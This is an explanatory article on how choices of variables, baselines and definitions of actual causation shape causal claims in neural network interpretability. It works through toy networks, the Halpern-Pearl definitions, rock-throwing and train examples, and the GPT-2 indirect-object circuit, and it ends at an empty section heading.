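# How choices of variables and baselines shape causal claims in interpretability

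## Neural networks as systems of structural equations

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network gives the outputs it does. Many of its explanations are causal. For example, a researcher may report that a certain word in the prompt, or a handful of the model's internal parts, caused a language model's answer. To support this claim, the researcher changes the word or the parts, runs the network again, and checks whether the answer changes. Different methods can identify different causes even on the same network and task, often because of choices the researcher made before the experiment. The main choices are which quantities to treat as variables and which alternative value (the baseline) to compare each one with.

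Those decisions are easiest to see when the network is written as a structural equation model. Such a model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the others. The equations also determine the effects of an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaves the other equations unchanged.

### A forward pass as a set of equations

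A neural network turns an input into an output in a single forward pass, in which each unit takes in numbers from earlier units and produces a number called its activation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how this process matches a structural equation model. The inputs are exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The activations and the output are endogenous variables, each with its own equation, and the equations determine their values once the inputs are set. If X appears in the equation for Z, the causal graph has an arrow from X to Z, so the network's computation graph is its causal graph. The equations describe how the network computes its output, and the paper does not claim that networks learn causal models of their training data.

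A very small network serves as the example throughout. It has two inputs, A and B, one hidden unit, H, and an output, Y. The equations are H = max(0, 1 − A − B) and Y = 1 − H, so Y = min(1, A + B). If each input is either 0 or 1, then Y is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. The case of interest is A = B = 1, where Y = 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network with this behaviour to illustrate saturation, where an output has reached its ceiling and more input cannot raise it.

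Suppose now that someone intervenes on H by replacing its equation, H = max(0, 1 − A − B), with H = 1. The equation for Y stays the same, so Y becomes 0. A and B are still 1, because they don't depend on H. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention and treats inputs in the same way. An input variable's equation sets it to a constant, and running the network on a new input replaces that constant. So changing a word in the prompt and changing an activation deep inside the model are the same kind of operation on different variables.

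This view of networks is fairly recent. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) introduced what its authors believed was the first method to use it to attribute a network's output to its inputs. By 2025, when *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* criticized the field's statistical habits, the view was standard in the study of network internals.

### Known equations, disputed causes

A neural network's structural equations are its trained weights and activation functions, and anyone with a copy of the model has all of them. Epidemiologists, by contrast, have to guess at the equation that relates smoking, diet and genes to heart disease, and much of the argument about causes in medicine is about what that equation looks like. Geiger and colleagues point out that the causal facts about a network are already known at the level of weights and activations. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and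 Ambiguous Effects*, calls networks complete causal graphs because they fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. A question such as "what would Y be on this input if H were 1?" has one answer, which can be found by running the model once with H set to 1.

Two researchers who disagree about what caused an output therefore still agree on the equations, unless one of them has made a mistake. Some of their disagreement may be sampling error, because most published effects are averages over a limited sample of prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this error as one of four ways interpretability results fail, and one that standard statistical practice can handle. It describes a deeper failure in which several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, so that the design of the study affects which one researchers find. A larger sample of prompts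 does not fix this problem.

What remains is the step from the equations to a causal claim, and every such claim makes four choices along the way.

- The variables. One can describe the toy network with A, B and Y alone, or add H, or treat the pair (A, B) as a single variable with four values.
- The baseline. "A was 1 rather than 0" and "A was 1 rather than 0.9" are different comparisons, and nothing in the equations prefers either.
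- The state of the other components. While A takes its baseline value, B can stay at 1 or go to a baseline value of its own.
- The outcome measured. This could be the exact value of Y, or only whether Y passes some threshold. In a language model it could be the probability of a word, or the gap between the scores of two words.

"This component caused the answer" is thus shorthand for saying that moving the component from its actual value to a particular baseline, with the rest of the network in a given state, changes a particular measure by a certain amount. Even this longer statement describes only the equations. Identifying an actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, also requires a definition of causation.

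### What three methods take in and return

Shapley attribution assigns a number to each feature of a network's input, such as a pixel or a word, using a reference value for each feature that the user supplies. It starts with every feature at its reference value, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible switching orders. Even ten features have 3,628,800 orders, so in practice people approximate. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, is one fast approximation. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) puts it in the same additive family as SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. In this family, the scores sum to the output on the actual input minus the output on the reference input. Shapley attribution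 is usually applied to inputs, in which case it gives no scores for the parts of the network between input and output.

Activation patching replaces the activation of one network component with another value and records the change in a chosen measure of the output. In an example from Mueller, a researcher runs the model on "The managers" and stores the activation of one component, such as a neuron. The researcher then runs the model on "The manager" twice, once unaltered and once with the stored activation in place of the neuron's own, and measures how much the model's preference for "is" over "are" changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the standard protocol in the opposite direction, with activations from the original input restored during a run on the altered one. Patching a baseline value into a run on the original input is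 called noising, and the reverse is called denoising. The replacement value can also be zero, an average over many prompts, or random noise. Researchers repeat the procedure for one component after another, rank the results, and use the ranking to assemble a circuit, a subset of the components said to carry out the task.

Causal abstraction also needs a hypothesis. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* as a way to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. The algorithm is written as a simple causal model, and an alignment map matches its variables to parts of the network's activations. The hypothesis as a whole is scored by the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm still agree on the output. The later *Causal Abstraction* gives an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True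 if both pairs match or neither does. The candidate algorithm has one variable for "the first pair matches" and one for "the second pair matches". On triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the answer is False. The intervention replaces the first variable's value with its value from a run on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair does not match. The algorithm's answer flips to True because neither pair now counts as matching. If the hypothesis is right, the network's answer also flips when the aligned neurons receive their activations from that other run. This operation on the network is the same as in patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose using "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as synonyms.

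### Heads, the residual stream and a sample task

The toy network is too small to show everything that happens in practice, so the larger example uses a transformer language model. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, is a running sum that each layer adds to. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, layer l updates the sum to z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l), where a(l) is the output of the attention layer and m(l) is the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each token it might produce next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

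An attention layer sums the outputs of several attention heads. Each head gathers information from some token positions, weighted by its attention pattern, and adds the result to the residual stream at another position. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Because all components add their outputs to the residual stream, a head's contribution reaches the model's output both directly and through every later component that takes the stream as input.

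The larger example is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in all), does this. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A person could solve the task in three steps: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and say the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does much the same with a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Head 9.6 in the table is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

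| Group | Heads | Role in the sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal by another route, which relies on the previous-token heads |
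| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

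Some groups are less clearly defined than others. Wang and colleagues describe three heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) as "fuzzy" members of their groups because their attention patterns are harder to read. They speculate that negative name movers may exist to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Membership in the backup group depends partly on a threshold that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. The group contains the eight heads that belonged to no other group and whose effect exceeded 2% once the name movers were removed. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers.

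This study illustrates all four choices. The variables were attention heads at particular token positions. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs in their main experiments, although the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The baseline was a set of prompts built on the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. The state of the other components depended on the experiment. When they traced the direct effect of a single head, they froze the other heads at their original activations. When they tested the finished circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average over the three-name prompts. The outcome was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

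That last choice affects how well the model appears to perform. GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" on 99.3% of prompts, but gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own run of the task, apparently because it counts a prompt as solved only when "Mary" is the predicted next token.

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when run without the other heads, a shortfall of 0.46. They also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup name movers, negative name movers and fuzzy heads, and its shortfall was only 0.1. By this test alone, the smaller circuit is the better list of causes. They preferred the larger one because of a second test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks that the two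 still perform alike. The smaller circuit fails this test readily. The larger one passes when the removed heads are a random selection or a whole group, but it is still incomplete, because a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the whole of the original logit difference.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this circuit the most common benchmark for methods that locate components, and the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. They attribute its credibility to the manual search that found it, in which researchers removed whole groups of heads together as well as one at a time.

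## How structural-equation accounts decide what caused an outcome

Claims about actual causes depend on what happened as well as on the equations. A network's equations are the same for every input. For example, Y = min(1, A + B) holds when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, illustrate this with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match can start. The equation for the fire gives the result of every intervention on the lightning and the match, but it does not determine whether there was a fire or which of them started it.

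What counts as a cause also depends on the definition of actual causation. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, describes actual causation as an overlay on a more basic causal structure. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many rules for identifying causes from that structure. In the toy network with A = B = 1, depending on the rule, A = 1 did not cause Y = 1, did cause it, or caused it only jointly with B = 1.

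### The but-for test

The simplest rule is the but-for test, which courts use to decide whether an act caused an injury. The act is a but-for cause if the injury would not have happened without it. In a structural equation model, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if X and Y actually have these values, and setting X to some other value would change Y.

Setting A to 0 and leaving B at 1 tests whether A = 1 is a but-for cause of the output. Then H = max(0, 1 − 0 − 1) = 0, so Y = 1 − 0 = 1, as before. Setting B to 0 and leaving A at 1 gives the same result. Neither input is therefore a but-for cause, although Y would have been 0 if both inputs had been 0. The hidden unit, whose value the inputs determine, is a but-for cause, because H is actually 0 and setting it to 1 changes Y to 0.

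The test fails here because the output is overdetermined, meaning that both inputs are active and either alone would produce it. Activation patching on one component at a time is a graded form of the but-for test and has the same weakness. Patching 0 into A, and then into B in a separate run, leaves the output unchanged both times. If the network instead computed max(0, A + B − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, patching either input alone would bring the output to 0, so both inputs would pass the test.

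### The 2005 definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed it to take place under altered circumstances. They published a first version of their definition in 2001 and a revised one in *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005). In the revised version, an event X = x, or a conjunction of such events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

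1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome depends on X under some witness. To find one, divide the model's variables into a set Z, which contains X and the process leading from X to the outcome, and a set W of variables off to the side. Then choose an alternative value x′ for X and a setting w for the variables in W. The choice must pass two checks:
   - (a) Setting X to x′ and W to w removes the outcome.
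   - (b) With X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs when any subset of W takes its values from w, even if any subset of Z goes back to its actual values.
3. X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Under this definition, only variables with equations in the model can be causes, so the inputs need their own equations, A = 1 and B = 1. Geiger and colleagues also treat them this way.

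On the toy network, A = 1 now passes with B in W, set to 0, and A, H and Y in Z. Check (a) holds because setting A and B to 0 gives H = 1 and Y = 0, which removes the outcome. Check (b) holds because, with A back at 1, Y is 1 whether B is 0 or 1, and resetting H to its actual value of 0 changes nothing. Minimality is automatic for a single event. By the same argument with the inputs exchanged, B = 1 is a cause. H = 0 is also a cause, since it passes the but-for test without any witness variables.

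Check (b) matters little in this network, but elsewhere it excludes false causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause of the rejection. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had been a woman with good credit, the bank would still have rejected her outright.

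Alice's credit does not qualify as a cause under a witness in which she is a man. It passes check (a), because good credit would get her the loan in that setting. It fails check (b), because a man with bad credit would also get the loan if "failed a credit check" were reset to its actual value. That variable is on the path from her credit to the decision, and its actual value is "no" because the bank never ran a check. Her gender does qualify as a cause, with "failed a credit check" held at "no", because she would then have got the loan as a man but not as a woman.

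Check (b) includes the words "any subset of W" because of a counterexample that Hopkins and Pearl raised against the 2001 version. A prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man shoots, or if a third man loads and shoots his own gun. In the actual case, the first man loads the gun, the second does not shoot, and the third does. The 2001 version allowed a witness in which the second man shoots and the third does not. Under that witness the death depends on the first man's loading, so the loading counted as a cause even though nobody fired that gun. The 2005 version requires that the death also occur when only part of the witness setting applies. If the third man does not shoot and the second behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so the loading is not a cause.

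The minimality condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl believed that minimality always reduces a cause to a single event, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that this is not true of their 2005 definition.

### The modified definition

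A witness in the 2005 definition can include values that never occurred, which leads to some strange verdicts. Suppose a candidate wins a two-candidate election by 17 votes to 2. Only the 17 supporters are causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate, who receives no votes, the two opponents become causes too. The witness is an imagined election in which eight supporters switch to the third candidate, making the count 9, 2 and 8. The victory then depends on each opponent's vote, because if either opponent also switched to the third candidate, the winner would only tie.

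*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses this example and offers a stricter definition, in which a witness may hold other variables only at the values they had in the actual run. This makes check (b) unnecessary, because setting X and the witness variables to their actual values reproduces the actual run, including its outcome.

This rule gives a different list of causes for the toy network. With A set to 0, a witness can hold B at 1, H at 0, both, or neither. Y is 1 in all four cases, so A = 1 is not a cause, and neither is B = 1. Their conjunction is a cause, because setting both inputs to 0 and holding nothing fixed gives H = 1 and Y = 0. It satisfies minimality because neither event is enough alone. Halpern calls each member of such a conjunction "part of a cause". H = 0 is still a cause by itself.

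Halpern sees merit in each form. It is natural to call the lightning and the match two causes of the fire, as the 2005 form allows. But the 2005 form gives the same list, A = 1 and B = 1, for the toy network and for max(0, A + B − 1), even though removing one input destroys the output only in the second network. Under the modified form, the inputs are a joint cause in the toy network and two individual causes in the other. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of ablation therefore learns more from the modified list.

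Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier definitions. Moving from the 2005 definition to the modified one can therefore remove an event from the list of causes or reduce it to part of a cause, but it cannot add an event. Every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions.

### Degree of responsibility

Both definitions give yes-or-no answers. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) turns the 2001 definition into a score based on how far a witness has to depart from the facts. If X = x is a cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on X. Otherwise, its degree is 0.

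In the toy network, the output depends on A only after one other change, setting B from 1 to 0, so k = 1 and A = 1 has responsibility 1/2. B = 1 also gets 1/2, while H = 0 gets 1 because Y depends on it with no other change. In the network that needs both inputs, A = 1 and B = 1 each get 1. The score therefore shows a difference between the two networks that is missing from the 2005 list of causes. If the toy network had n inputs, all equal to 1, and Y = min(1, X₁ + … + Xₙ), each input would get 1/n.

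Responsibility scores have no fixed total. Chockler and Halpern compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. In the first, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each of the 11 voters has responsibility 1/6, for a total of 11/6. In the second, each of the six winning votes is decisive and gets 1, for a total of 6. SHAP and DeepLIFT scores, by contrast, must add up to the difference between two outputs.

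Low responsibility can be a sign of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern describe an application to program verification, where a specification might require that some condition eventually holds. If it holds in three states of the program, each state has responsibility 1/3, and the program still meets the specification if the condition fails in any two of them. Similarly, A's score of 1/2 in the toy network means that Y keeps its value if one input is lost. It isn't evidence that A is only half as important to the computation as a component with a score of 1.

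The formula gives every change equal weight, however far-fetched, and uses only the witness with the fewest changes. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over many witnesses, with weights chosen by the analyst. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting score is positive exactly when the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. Their aim is partly to avoid the computation of an exhaustive search, which has to check every set of other variables that a witness could hold fixed. For one attention head in GPT-2 small, which has 143 other heads, there are 2¹⁴³ such sets, or about 10⁴³. Sampling makes the problem manageable, but it can miss a dependence that appears in only a few witnesses.

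### Rival accounts

Other accounts differ mainly in how they treat the rest of the model during the test. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, looks for an active route, which is a chain of variables from cause to effect along which the effect still depends on the cause when variables on other routes between them keep their actual values. In the toy network, the only route from A to Y runs through H, and B is not on it. There is therefore nothing to hold fixed, so the test reduces to the but-for test and neither input is a cause. Hitchcock also considers a looser variant in which variables off the route can change within a "redundancy range". B can then be set to 0, because Y stays at 1 while A is 1. With B at 0, Y depends on A, so A is a cause, and the same reasoning makes B a cause.

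Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, discusses a rule he calls the H-account. It resembles the 2005 definition, but the witness must leave every variable on the path from cause to effect at its actual value. In the toy network, setting B to 0 while A is 1 leaves H at 0 and Y at 1, so each input is a cause. Halpern objects with a model in which a voting machine adds up two votes. The toy network can be changed in the same way by adding a variable S = A + B between the inputs and H. Setting B to 0 then moves S from 2 to 1, so neither input is a cause. Hall thinks structural-equation accounts go wrong because they leave out the difference between a system's default state and deviations from it. He proposed his own theory, and Hitchcock (2009) replied to it in *Structural Equations and Causation: Six Counterexamples*.

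Beckers and Vennekens start instead from an idea legal theorists call NESS, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) restates their definition in these terms. An event must contribute to the outcome in the NESS sense and, roughly, its absence would not have contributed to the same outcome. In the toy network, A = 1 is sufficient for Y = 1 without B. Had A been 0, B would have produced the output and A = 0 would have contributed nothing. So A = 1 is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B = 1.

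Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions of causation in seven papers. To apply the latest, one leaves open whether the cause and the effect occurred, then supposes that the cause did, and checks whether the effect follows. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) works through a case with the same structure as the toy network, and each event counts as a cause.

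| Account | Is A = 1 a cause of Y = 1? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | Y stays at 1 when only A changes |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Yes | B can go to 0 during the test |
| Halpern, modified | Only jointly with B = 1 | B can stay at 1 or change as part of the cause |
| Hitchcock, active route | No | B is on no other route from A to Y |
| H-account | Yes | H stays at 0 when B goes to 0 |
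| Beckers and Vennekens | Yes | A = 1 is sufficient without B |
| Andreas and Günther, latest | Yes | Y = 1 follows from A = 1 with B left open |

Accounts based on very different ideas can still identify the same causes in every case. Andreas and Günther present their latest definition as an alternative to counterfactual accounts, but Beckers proves that it is equivalent both to a counterfactual definition and to one of their earlier definitions, which they classed as a regularity theory. A small formal change, such as whether B may go to 0, can affect which causes a definition identifies much more than the philosophy behind it does.

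Test cases have not settled which definition is right. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and Hitchcock concludes in a 2021 survey that none fits every judgment people make. Beckers reports that Andreas and Günther have changed their minds about some of the examples they use as evidence. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) bases its definition on the purpose of causal claims rather than on test cases. Beckers takes that purpose to be communicating and learning a causal model efficiently.

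There may also be more than one concept to define. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer, 2021) separates plain counterfactual dependence, which shows that intervening on one factor alone could prevent the outcome, from dependence that appears only when other factors stay at their actual values. If different concepts serve different purposes, the best list of causes for a network depends on what the researcher wants to do. A researcher who wants to switch off Y in the toy network by changing its inputs needs the modified definition's joint cause, because changing only one input leaves Y at 1. They need the 2005 list to find every input that could have produced Y without the other.

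## How the set of variables changes the verdict

Two people who accept the same facts and the same definition of actual cause can still list different causes because one of them left out a variable. The standard example is preemption, in which one event causes the outcome and stops a backup that would otherwise have caused it. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Most people agree that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not, but neither throw passes the but-for test.

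### Three variables or five

The simplest model that Halpern and Hitchcock consider has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its equation is BS = max(ST, BT). This is the toy network's equation with inputs of 0 and 1, so the results are the same: each throw is a cause on its own under the 2005 definition, but only the two together are a cause under the modified definition. No definition that relies on the equation alone could distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, because swapping their names leaves the equation unchanged. The model would fit just as well if both rocks hit at the same instant.

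A better model adds SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact):

- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When both children throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Suzy's throw is still a cause under the 2005 definition, with BT = 0 as the witness. If ST is also 0, neither rock hits and BS = 0, so check (a) holds. If ST is 1, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whatever Billy does, so check (b) holds too.

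The same argument for Billy fails at check (b). With ST = 0 as the witness, BS depends on BT. But the bottle must also shatter when variables on Billy's path are reset to their actual values, and BH was actually 0. With ST = 0, BT = 1 and BH = 0, BS = max(0, 0) = 0. No other witness works either. If the witness fixes BH, BT cannot affect the bottle. If BH is on the path instead, the bottle does not shatter once BH is reset to 0.

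The modified definition gives the same answer more directly. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, BS becomes 0. Suzy's throw, previously only part of a cause, is now a cause by itself, and Billy's throw is no longer part of any cause.

Both models give the same result for the bottle under every combination of throws, but the new variables add a path from ST through SH and BH to BS, along which Suzy's rock stops Billy's from hitting the bottle. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a variable that only lengthens an existing path, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, does not change which events count as causes. They argue that to support a claim of preemption, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause. In a murder trial, this might be the side from which the bullet entered the body.

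In the toy network, adding H only lengthens the paths from A and B to Y, so both inputs remain causes under the 2005 definition. A second network has hidden units P = max(0, A) and Q = max(0, B − P), and output Y = P + Q. It gives the same outputs as the toy network when A and B are each 0 or 1. But at A = B = 1, P = 1 and Q = 0. This case has the structure of the five-variable rock model, with A as Suzy, so A = 1 is a cause and B = 1 is not. A researcher who records only A, B and Y cannot tell the two networks apart and has to list the same causes for both.

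Here the extra variables correspond to real units, but *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2018) says they need not. It discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which a bulb lights if a switch points left and the left battery is in, or if the switch points right and the right battery is in. Both batteries are in, and the switch points right. The 2005 definition counts the left battery as a cause, because the light depends on it under a witness in which the switch points left. Adding one variable for "lit by the left battery" and another for "lit by the right battery" rules out the left battery as a cause, for the same reason that adding BH rules out Billy.

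The same equation also fits a different story, in which the right battery acts as the switch. When the right battery is in, the bulb lights if the left battery is in or the switch points right. When the right battery is out, the bulb lights only if the left battery is in and the switch points left. If the model includes variables for these two mechanisms, the left battery is a cause after all. Halpern calls these "structuring" variables and accepts that they may have no physical counterpart. He adds that including a variable commits the modeller to the possibility of intervening on it.

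### Variables that cannot be set separately

Halpern and Hitchcock show that Suzy's throw no longer qualifies as a cause if SH and BH are replaced with a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. This variable can describe the actual case, in which exactly one rock hits the intact bottle, but it cannot represent the case in which both rocks miss, which is needed to show that Suzy's throw is a cause. The bottle shatters whichever value the variable takes, so no witness makes the shattering depend on her throw.

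Their diagnosis is that the values of one variable should be mutually exclusive, but "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" could both happen. The values of different variables should not be logically related. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. The philosopher David Lewis excluded such pairs by adding a condition to his counterfactual theory of causation. Without this exclusion, a structural equation model could have one variable for saying "hello" and another for saying it loudly, and an intervention could set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which is impossible.

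Whether a variable breaks this rule depends on what it stands for. In the toy network, S = A + B. If S is a hidden unit, a researcher can overwrite it with 0 while both inputs are 1, and the network will still run. If S is only shorthand for the sum of the inputs, then A = B = 1 with S = 0 is a contradiction, and S does not belong in a model that already contains A and B.

The rule is harder to apply when a train can reach a station by either of two tracks. An engineer throws a switch that sends the train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. Did throwing the switch cause the arrival? Let SW = 1 if the engineer throws the switch.

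Throwing the switch (SW = 1) is not a cause of the train's arrival if SW is the only other variable, because the train arrives whether SW is 0 or 1. Suppose the modeller adds LT and RT for the train being on the left and right tracks, with LT = SW, RT = 1 − SW, and arrival = max(LT, RT). If RT is held at its actual value of 0 and SW is set to 0, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so SW = 1 is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock object that LT and RT are arguably not independent, since one train cannot be on both tracks. They recommend LB and RB, which are 1 if the left or right track, respectively, is blocked. Both are actually 0. The 2005 definition allows RB = 1 as a witness. The train then arrives only if the engineer throws the switch, so SW = 1 is again a cause. The modified definition does not allow that witness, so SW = 1 is a cause only together with the right track being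 clear.

| Candidate cause | Variables besides the candidate and the outcome | 2005 definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Billy's throw | Cause | Only jointly with Billy's throw |
| Suzy's throw | Billy's throw, a hit variable for each rock | Cause | Cause |
| Suzy's throw | Billy's throw, one variable for whose rock hits | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Throwing the switch | None | Not a cause | Not a cause |
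| Throwing the switch | Train on left track, train on right track | Cause | Cause |
| Throwing the switch | Left track blocked, right track blocked | Cause | Only jointly with the right track being clear |

Requiring variables to be independent is not enough to choose between the train models. In the two-part survey *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald points out that a second train could have been on the line. Both tracks could then be occupied at once, so LT and RT are independent unless the number of trains is fixed at one. McDonald therefore proposes that a model is accurate only relative to a "modal profile", a specification of how the situation could have varied. This explains why careful people disagree about the switch, but they still have to choose the profile.

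### Adding variables without changing the old results

If two extra variables can remove Billy's throw from the list of causes, further variables might put it back. Halpern and Hitchcock raised this question of stability, and Halpern later answered it for the 2005 definition. His answer requires a limit on what a modeller may add. For example, adding to the five-variable model a copy of BT that shatters the bottle by itself would make Billy's throw a cause, but only by giving his rock a new way to break the bottle.

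Halpern requires the larger model to be a conservative extension of the smaller one. It must keep all the old variables and the same outside conditions, and setting all but one of the old variables must give the remaining one the same value in both models. The new variables can therefore show how an old result comes about but cannot change it. The five-variable rock model is a conservative extension of the three-variable one. Adding the copy of BT does not produce a conservative extension, because when BT = 1 and SH = BH = 0, the bottle is whole in the smaller model but broken in the larger one.

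Even conservative additions can change a verdict infinitely often. Halpern's construction begins with two unrelated events, C = 1 and E = 1.

1. Add a variable X that is 1 unless someone intervenes on it, and let E be 0 only when C and X are both 0. C and E behave as before while X is left alone, so the extension is conservative. But C = 1 is now a cause of E = 1, with X = 0 as the witness.
2. Add X′, which copies X. Let E be 0 if C, X and X′ are all 0, or if C is 1 and X differs from X′. This is also conservative, because X and X′ never differ without an intervention. C = 1 is no longer a cause. To make E depend on C, a witness must bring both X and X′ to 0. Check (b) then covers the case where C is 1 and only one of them has moved, and this mismatch makes E 0.
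3. Add a new variable that works like X in step 1, then a copy of it, and so on.

The verdict also alternates under the modified definition. In the same sequence, C = 1 is part of a cause, together with the newest uncopied variable, after each odd-numbered addition, but is not part of any cause after each even-numbered addition.

Each return to "cause" depends on setting a new variable to a value that its equation would not give it. Halpern blocks these returns with a normality ordering, which ranks complete states of a model by how typical they are. A witness counts only if the state it produces is at least as normal as the actual one. He also assumes that a state fails this standard whenever a new variable departs from its equation. Under these conditions, a single event that is not a cause cannot become one in any conservative extension, though a cause can still become a non-cause, as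 Billy's throw does.

The proof assumes that the event becomes a cause in the larger model and considers two cases for the witness. If the witness gives every new variable the value its equation would produce anyway, holding those variables fixed makes no difference. Because the extension is conservative, the rest of the witness then also works in the smaller model, so the event was already a cause there. If the witness gives any new variable a different value, the state is too abnormal for the witness to count.

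Conjunctions are an exception because the minimality condition prevents a pair of events from being a cause if either event is a cause by itself. Adding a variable can stop the single event from being a cause, which allows the pair to become one, and adding another variable can then stop the pair from being a cause. Halpern gives an example with a vote that two scanners record. But even a conjunction cannot go from cause to non-cause and back to cause.

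Halpern admits that the assumption about new variables is strong, but he thinks it is often reasonable in practice, since people would probably have noticed a variable sooner if it mattered in ordinary conditions. It is less reasonable for experiments on networks. When Wang and colleagues traced the direct effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small, they froze the other heads at their original activations. A frozen head generally stops following its equation once its inputs change. If those heads are the added variables, the assumption means that the states the experiment creates cannot serve as witnesses.

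Adding variables can also make up for a weaker definition. In the prisoner example, the 2001 definition wrongly counted loading an unfired gun as a cause of death, but it gives the right answer when the model includes a variable for "the second man fires a loaded gun". Halpern proves that whenever the 2001 definition counts a single event as a cause and the 2005 definition does not, there is a conservative extension of the model in which the 2001 definition no longer counts it either. The added variables can be artificial, and modelers are not always free to choose them. In work by Beer and colleagues on software errors, which Halpern cites, the program's specification determined the variables, and some cases needed the 2005 condition.

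### Woodward's criteria

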